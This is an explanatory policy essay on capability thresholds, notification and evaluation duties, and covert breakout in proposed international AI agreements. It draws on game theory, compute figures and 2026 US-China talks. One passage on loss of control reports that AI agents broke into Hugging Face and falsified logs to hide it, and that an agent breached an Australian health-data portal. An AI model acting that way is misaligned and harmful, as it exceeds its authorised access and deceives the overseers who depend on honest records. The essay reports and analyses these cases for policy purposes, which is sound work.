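# Shared capability thresholds for frontier AI: notification, evaluation and the exposure of secret development

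## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an AI model can do, at which an agreed duty begins. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would have states adopt such thresholds jointly, much as arms-control treaties set limits on missiles, so that a dangerous advance in one country becomes the business of the others. The proposals concern frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The reasoning behind them runs in six steps:

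1. States name a capability as a *shared concern*: one that endangers all of them, whoever develops it first.
2. They fix the threshold, the level at which the capability becomes serious enough for duties to begin.
3. A state whose developers reach the threshold has a *notification duty*. It must tell the other states, or a common body, that a model has reached the line or soon will.
4. The notice sets off an *evaluation duty*: the state must have the model tested by a procedure that the others accept.
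5. A state that develops such a model without declaring it has therefore broken the agreement.
6. Evidence of the breach reaches the other states, and they can respond.

### What each step assumes

Calling a capability a shared concern assumes that rival governments see it as a danger to themselves and not only as a prize. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, makes a similar assumption in urging governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. A red line is stricter than the thresholds described here, because a state that reaches a threshold may continue as long as it tells the others and has the model tested.

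States must define the threshold capability so exactly that two laboratories which distrust each other would agree on whether a given model has crossed it. The threshold must also come early in a model's development, because a duty that begins only once a dangerous model is finished and copied leaves little time to act.

Notification assumes that a government knows what its companies have built. It also assumes that disclosure will harm the government less than silence, which is far from obvious, since rivals can learn from a notice who is ahead. Schemes for reporting AI incidents partly avoid this problem because they require a report only after a failure, whereas a capability notice would be due simply because a developer had succeeded. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, proposes that companies report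 serious safety failures, such as the theft of a model or a harmful autonomous cyberattack, within about 72 hours.

Evaluation assumes that tests reveal what a model can do, not just what it did during testing, and that a state will give outsiders access to some of its most valuable software. Campaigners have drafted clauses for this step in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article IV of the draft, a state would hand over checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) at the request of an international agency, which could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

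A state's silence about a project is a breach only if the state is a *state party*, meaning it has accepted the agreement, and only if the duty to declare covers developing a model as well as releasing it. The parties also need to agree on what belongs in a *declaration*, a state's formal statement of its relevant chips, data centres, training runs or models. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a project is undeclared. The campaigners' draft adds a presumption about motive in *Article II*, which treats unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state caught with a hidden project would then find it hard to argue that its purpose was harmless.

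A state can break a treaty for years without anyone finding out. The last step therefore depends on facts that no legal text can settle: whether a hidden project leaves traces, whether somebody finds them, whether the finder can show them without exposing its own spies or satellites, and whether other governments believe the evidence and care enough to act. *Verification* means the methods parties use to check that declarations are true and complete. The campaigners' Article IV requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report it. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge the matter independently.

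### A conditional argument, and the state of the law

The six steps form a conditional argument. If states agree on the concern, can define and measure the threshold, and the remaining assumptions hold, then secret development becomes an offence that other states can prove. A reader can accept that reasoning and still doubt any of the premises. If each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. Those numbers are illustrative, and the steps are hardly independent, since states that trust each other enough to agree on a threshold would probably also find it easier to report to each other. The other steps could still be worthwhile if one failed. For example, an agreement that could not expose cheats might still produce useful notices from states that meant to comply.

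No treaty known to be in force in late November 2026 contains this chain. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, is legally binding, but its obligations protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance by having users told when content is AI-generated, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. That is a much smaller commitment than promising to disclose a capability, and no such promise has come to light. The nearest thing to a notification duty between the leading powers is a planned US-China channel for serious AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according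 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds in text cut into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same parameters further, using worked examples, ratings of the model's answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

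The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the training method, but does not specify the model's capabilities directly. A capability threshold therefore refers to something that even the developer can learn only by testing the model, during or after training.

The size of the run is much easier to know in advance. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, then needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, would take nearly five centuries to finish the run. Ten thousand of them would take about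 two and a half weeks. This is why such runs need large data centres and why treaty proposals give attention to chips.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals published since 2023, note a disagreement over whether this count should include only pre-training or also the computation used in post-training and in running the finished model.

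### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

An agreement could base its duties on the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities or the risk it poses. If the danger is an engineered pandemic, a *compute threshold* would cover every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, measured in FLOP, whatever the model can do. A *capability threshold* would cover every model able to guide a non-expert through making the pathogen, however little computation went into training it. A *risk threshold* would cover every model whose release raised the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than, say, one in ten thousand a year.

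The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, compares thresholds based on computation, risk and capability. Computation is simple to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Better algorithms let smaller models do what once took larger ones, so a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model and make evaluators test many harmless ones. The Forum would use it at most as an initial filter. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, and aviation regulators do set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, but neither the data nor that understanding exists for frontier AI. Capability thresholds fall in between, since capability is more closely tied to harm than a FLOP count and easier to measure than a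 probability. But they can leave out how people would use the system after release. The brief also describes a fourth approach, which involves starting from an intolerable outcome and checking whether a model would uniquely enable some scenario that leads to it.

The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and that seems right for a company making decisions about its own models. Between rival states, compute thresholds may well work better, because outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can inspect a capability. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use training compute, at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One reason researchers give for using compute is that chips are physical and their supply is concentrated. PauseAI, a campaign group, adds expected capabilities to its trigger but concedes that they are hard to predict. Scholefield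 and colleagues recommend a compute threshold above which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models and could pause their development.

Only a minority of designs therefore use the six-step chain in its pure form, with capability as the trigger. A workable agreement might use computation to decide which models to test and capability to decide what happens next.

### From company policy to treaty proposal

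Capability thresholds come from AI companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that studies and tests AI models, traces the history of these policies. METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The thresholds most often covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

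For example, a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because "significantly help" would mean little without a baseline, the policy that METR quoted measured it against what the same people could achieve in up to a year with funding and the online resources available in 2023.

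Under a company policy, crossing a capability threshold obliges the company to protect the model better against theft and to restrict its use. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared also set conditions for halting development. But the company itself sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and all twelve policies provide for their own revision. The policies give other governments no right to be told of a crossing or to test the model. A treaty would also use a capability threshold, but would attach different obligations to crossing it.

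### "Breakout"

The term "breakout", used here for racing past an agreed limit, comes from nuclear policy. There it means that a state turns its civilian enrichment plants to military use and rushes to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before anyone can stop it. Analysts measure the danger by breakout time, the interval between the decision and having the material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen that interval from two or three months to at least a year by limiting centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. Specialists sometimes use a separate word, "sneakout", for cases where a state does the work in secret plants.

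In the AI setting, both routes are called breakout. *Covert breakout* means secretly developing a capability above an agreed threshold, without notification or evaluation. *Open breakout* means developing it publicly, by withdrawing from the agreement or defying it. Exposure matters only against covert breakout, because open breakout is already public.

The analogy is looser than the shared word suggests. An inspector who knows the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile can work out roughly how long it would take to produce a bomb's worth of uranium. An analyst who knows the number of chips can work out how long a training run of a given size would take, as in the calculation above, but not what the resulting model will be able to do.

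### One model through the six steps

Suppose that a group of states agrees that AI able to guide a science graduate through making a pandemic pathogen endangers them all. They set the threshold by a laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins. A model crosses it if novices who use the model finish the work twice as often as novices who have only the internet. A company in one of these states starts a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two-thirds of the way through, a checkpoint crosses the threshold. The company tells its government, which has ten days to notify the common body. The government does so, and evaluators repeat the trial inside the company's data centre and confirm the result. Suppose instead that the government orders the company to keep quiet and moves the run to a military site. The model and its capability are the same, but the state is in breach from the eleventh day. Eight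 months later, an engineer leaves the country with the test records, and another government matches them to satellite pictures of new power lines and cooling equipment at the site. That government takes the records and pictures to the common body, which sends them to every state party. Each state then decides whether to demand an inspection, cut off the supply of chips, or do nothing.

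## Why rival states might treat a capability as a shared concern

Rival states share a concern about a capability only if each government fears it even when its own developers have it first. Governments rarely think this way about weapons. A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows when they might.

### Racing and restraint

Take two states, A and B. Each can restrain itself, which here means developing above the threshold only with notice and testing, or it can race ahead in secret. Three quantities decide what they do:

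- *D* is the expected damage to each state from one racing project, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. It falls on both states equally, whoever runs the project, and two projects do twice the damage.
- *G* is the gain to a state that races while the other restrains itself.
- *S* is the loss to a state that restrains itself while the other races.

If both race, neither gains a lead and both suffer the damage from two projects. Each pair in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's, with mutual restraint counted as zero. The numbers are illustrative, with D at 4 and S at 6 throughout.

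| Choices | Payoffs in symbols | With G at 2 | With G at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B restrains itself | G − D, −S − D | −2, −10 | 2, −10 |
| A restrains itself, B races | −S − D, G − D | −10, −2 | −10, 2 |
| Both race | −2D, −2D | −8, −8 | −8, −8 |

When G is 2, each state does best by doing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −2 by racing. If B races, A gets −10 by holding back and −8 by racing. Both states like mutual restraint best. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt. A state in this position races only because it is afraid of holding back alone.

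When G is 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone gets 2, more than the 0 it gets if both hold back, and racing is also the better choice if the other state races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −8 when they could have had 0.

Two rival states face an assurance problem when the danger from a capability (D) is larger than the gain from being ahead (G) but smaller than the loss from being left behind (S). If D is smaller than both G and S, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If D is larger than both, each state would hold back even if the other did not, and a treaty would add little.

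Information about the other side matters much more in the assurance problem. Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability q. With G at 2, A expects −10(1 − q) from restraint and −2q − 8(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better if q is above one half. The general condition is q > (S − D)/(S − G). A higher estimate of the danger therefore lowers the confidence A needs in B. With D at 5 instead of 4, any q above one quarter is enough. An inspection report could change A's decision, and so could convincing evidence that the technology is more dangerous than A had thought.

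In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 more than restraint at every value of q, so A would race even if it knew that B was keeping its word. Evidence about B helps only if somebody acts on it. If a state that races alone is caught with probability d and then pays a penalty of 4, its gain over restraint becomes 2 − 4d. This is negative once d exceeds one half, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

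Nobody can measure these quantities, so governments act on their own guesses. Some American statements imply a large G. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Los Angeles Times describes a prevailing theory that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, would own a system that keeps improving itself and leaves competitors behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead, reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026), concerns S. A large G rules out an assurance problem, but a large S does not.

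Chinese leaders may put G lower. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders see several races and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described a suspicion in the United States that this talk of applications may be a feint to cover an AGI programme hidden in the mountains. This suspicion is a doubt about q, and in an assurance problem such doubt can be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. A large G on one side alone can also start a race, because the other state will expect its rival to race and will do better by racing too.

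### Which harms would reach both states

D includes only damage that reaches both states. A weapon that one state can aim at the other belongs under G and S, since it makes having the lead more valuable and lacking it more frightening. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction to VOA, separating AI incidents that are accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from those that are deliberate attacks.

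GCSP lists four dangers that recur in the policies of the major powers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Mass manipulation is a poor fit for a shared concern, because a government running a propaganda campaign chooses its audience and may well be pleased with the result.

**Biological weapons.** A contagious pathogen is the clearest case of harm that crosses borders, because an outbreak in one country can reach the other within days. Chemical weapons and non-contagious agents such as anthrax do most of their damage near the place of release. A government also seems to gain little from having the capability first. The company thresholds described earlier concern models that help people with a basic scientific education, and a government with its own weapons scientists has little use for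 that help. Terrorists would benefit most, and both governments fear them. In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to ensure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as The Straits Times reported in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The case for shared concern is weaker if the model can also help experts design new pathogens, because a state programme might want that.

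**Cyberattack.** Malicious software crosses borders easily and can harm the state that released it. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, began in Ukraine and disrupted companies in many countries, including Russia. But both states also want this capability for spying and war, so G is large. Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in government and industry regard it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. China's alarm was presumably about S as much as D, since an American company owned the model. The concern the two states can plausibly share is about accidents and criminals. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital by mistake.

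**Loss of control over agents.** An AI agent is a program, built on a model, that carries out tasks in many steps, such as browsing websites and running code. If an agent does something harmful that nobody ordered, no government gains an advantage, and it could reach any country through the internet. By the logic of the payoff table, this should be the most purely shared of the three concerns. But it has been the hardest to take seriously, because until recently most of the evidence came from thought experiments and laboratory tests.

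In July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA calls a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data the same year. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to alert each other.

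The Australian case is the better evidence of shared exposure because an American company's software entered a foreign government's system, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. But Australia is a close ally of the United States and had little reason to suspect an attack, while China would have more. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche noted that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him on this. An escaped agent could therefore cause a military crisis between the two powers, in addition to any damage to the computers. No such incident between them has been reported so far, so shared exposure for the two countries that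 matter most is inferred from incidents elsewhere.

Chinese technical bodies now name the same danger. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is non-binding guidance, but by officially listing deceptive models as a risk, the committee has moved some way from the position Chinese diplomats took two years earlier.

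### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023, and agreed to send delegations to Geneva the following May. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls on technology. At a minimum, the two delegations had come to discuss different problems, though the newspaper's named witnesses are former American officials and a Chinese account might well emphasize different things.

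In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. This is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how journalists often describe it. A state could honour that commitment and still have AI sift early-warning data or recommend targets. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

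Interest returned in May 2026, after Mythos appeared. Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May. Bessent did not think there would be such discussions if China were leading, The Daily Signal reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the world.

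China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the trade meetings, American officials proposed that each side notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) puts that round "in November", while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised it by November.

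The Chinese and American accounts of the September agreement match on substance. The Chinese account adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. The White House adds that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?* that Beijing's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to say "AI". The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology, and agreement on a capability threshold would need far more exact shared language.

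Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country that is ahead does not open its technology to the other side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States is ahead by a year or more.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, besides setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest that either government has come in public to the evaluation step of the six-step argument, but it still falls far short, because two laboratories can compare testing methods without giving each other access to their models. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce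 Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

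Trump's account went further. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he said, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or how they would apply. No joint text has appeared, and the Global Times report on the meeting does not mention guardrails. On present evidence, the two leaders discussed the idea and Trump announced it, which falls well short of a formal agreement.

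Bessent described yet another result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both formulas, which differ because the second would leave smaller operations to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At least in the Chinese reports, Xi's remark about human control covered AI in general, not military decisions specifically. The two presidents may sincerely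 believe that they agreed on something while having different commitments in mind.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. VOA had reported that it was expected during or around the Shenzhen summit. The presidents talked about AI there, and either government could call that the next exchange, but no report of a separate session between officials had appeared by late November 2026.

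These statements concern incidents, misuse and human control, and none identifies a level of capability at which duties would begin. In terms of the six-step argument, the two governments have begun to name shared concerns but have not started on thresholds.

### How much room there is for agreement

Sullivan gives the most direct explanation of why Geneva went badly. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Under the model, that suspicion can be reasonable. The payoff table gives both states zero for mutual restraint, which assumes that they start level. If B is behind, restraint may freeze the gap, and B might value that outcome at −3. B's payoff from racing alone is −2 when G is 2, so B would race even if it fully shared A's fear of the technology and trusted A to comply. An agreement would have to offer B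 something to make up for the frozen gap, such as access to chips or to the benefits of the leading models, but in November 2026 American policy was moving away from such offers.

Americans have a similar suspicion. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times warns that China could win concessions in talks by pleading that it is behind, as Washington now thinks it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Both suspicions could be correct, since a state that really is behind has good reason to say so in negotiations.

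Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be about as much as the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. In the model, a close race keeps G large for both sides, because each still hopes to win. Chan is more hopeful, because he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan also told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If talks depend on American confidence in that lead, they may stop when the gap narrows, which is when the danger of a race would be greatest.

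The doubters have a good case against treaties but a weaker one against any talks at all, and few of them make the second. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymaker supported formal discussions with China on AI governance. Within four months the two governments had held a first session and announced a second. McGuire himself thinks that dialogue could help each side understand the risks. The model supports this view, because a government that raises its estimate of D after talks needs less trust in its rival before restraint makes sense. For the same reason, the change in China's official list of risks may matter more than the summit statements.

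So far the two governments have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which Lonergan classes as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they come without verification or enforcement. Lonergan looks for guidance in the United States and Soviet Union's use of such measures during the Cold War, but warns that the politics and the technology are different now.

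Confidence-building suits an assurance problem, where each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other. But the planned channel, many details of which are still missing, would carry information about accidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a call from Washington might convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would still not learn from the call whether an American laboratory was hiding a model above an agreed threshold.

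## Where the line is drawn and how a crossing is recognised

Nobody knows that a model has crossed a capability threshold until somebody tests it. Suppose a treaty's only requirement were that states give notice of any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. In practice, the duty would apply only to developers who tested for that ability. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice could let its laboratories train such a model, forbid them to test it on biology, and truthfully say that it knew of no crossing.

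Domestic courts deal with wilful ignorance by holding people responsible for what they should have known. That works badly between rival states, because the accuser would have to prove the result of a test nobody ran, on a model it cannot access.

Treaty designers usually put a duty to test ahead of the duty to notify, and tie it to something that can be measured before anyone knows what the model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe training compute as an "initial filter", a phrase from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. The number of chips in use or the score on a short automated test could serve the same purpose. An early sign then obliges the state to have the model tested, and the test decides whether the model has reached the threshold. A state that skips the test is in breach whatever the model can do, and other governments have at least some hope of establishing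 the breach from outside.

An early trigger will flag many harmless models, and their developers will lose time and money, but missing a dangerous model is worse. A model trained with less than the trigger amount is never tested. Designers therefore have a reason to set the trigger well below the level at which they expect trouble, though they disagree widely about how far below.

### One imagined model

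Suppose a group of states sets the trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP of planned training. A company in one of them plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the earlier rule of thumb, that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company has 20,000 H100 chips, which together sustain about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run will take about 52 days. The duty to test applies before training starts, because the planned compute exceeds the trigger.

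The agreement calls for a short test when the training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, another each time the total doubles, and one at the end. The test has 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and a computer marks the answers within the hour. A score of 50 or more obliges the state to arrange a full trial. The checkpoint tested after two weeks, at 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 31, and the one tested after four weeks, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 56.

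For the full trial, evaluators recruit 200 science graduates and randomly assign half to work with the model, while the other half have only the internet. As in the earlier example, the threshold is a doubling of the success rate at a harmless laboratory task. Twelve people succeed with the internet alone and 27 succeed with the model, which is 2.25 times as many, so the model has crossed the threshold.

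The trial takes twelve weeks and begins when only about three weeks of training remain, so a finished model will exist for about nine weeks before anyone knows whether it is above the threshold. The states have to decide in advance whether to pause training during the trial or keep the finished model locked in the data centre. A lower pass mark on the short test would start the trial sooner but also send more harmless models through it.

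They must also decide who bears the burden of proof. With groups of this size, the usual 95 per cent margin of error puts the true ratio between about 1.2 and 4.2. If the other states must show that the ratio is above two, they have not done so, and the model is not treated as over the line. If the developer must show that it is below two, the model is over the line, but so is almost every other model. Even if twelve people had succeeded in each group, meaning that the model made no difference, the range would still have reached 2.1. The evaluators would need about 400 people to clear a useless model comfortably.

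Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether regulators should require proof of danger or proof of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, so he recommends tests that would persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would instead require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti also observes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. That is a good reason to use short tests to clear models, and tests closer to real tasks to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

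### Compute lines in law and in draft treaties

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on the developer, who may argue that the model does not belong in that category. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but his successor rescinded the order. California's governor vetoed a bill with the same threshold.

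Most proposals for international agreements start much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one line for monitoring and a higher one for prohibition. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The campaigner Tolga Bilge proposes a treaty under which a joint international laboratory would develop the larger models and nobody would develop the largest. The last column of the table shows how long the 20,000 chips in the example would take to reach each line.

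| Training compute (FLOP) | Source | What applies above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 21 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Development only in a joint laboratory | 3½ hours |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | 14 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge | Prohibition | 36 days |
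| 10²⁶ | Biden's order (rescinded) | Reporting to the US government | 145 days |

Of these thresholds, only the EU's is law, and the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the level where the EU starts to require paperwork, because the two thresholds have different purposes. EU legislators wanted to cover only the few most advanced models. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, and they argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that guessing too high would do enormous harm. They therefore set the cap slightly below the models of 2025. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

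MIRI's upper line has no second stage of testing. Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be unlawful, even if the resulting model were harmless. This makes a violation easier to define than in any scheme that depends on capability. However, the ban would also cover a great many models that would have turned out to be harmless, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept that.

MIRI's scheme also relies on counting chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. An owner within the chip limit could therefore cross the lower line unobserved, but would be very unlikely to reach the upper one.

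The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is closer to the two-stage design, because crossing its compute threshold triggers an audit but does not by itself determine what happens to the model. The auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance.

Whether a developer has crossed the line can depend on which compute is counted, which is still unsettled. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ on post-training is above a 10²⁵ line only if post-training counts. The threshold also needs regular revision as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler think it might need revising every couple of months. A regulator could perhaps revise it that often, but two rival governments that had to agree on each change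 probably could not, unless they gave the job to a technical body and promised in advance to accept its figures.

### Company thresholds in 2026

AI companies start from the other end, with the capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

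In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

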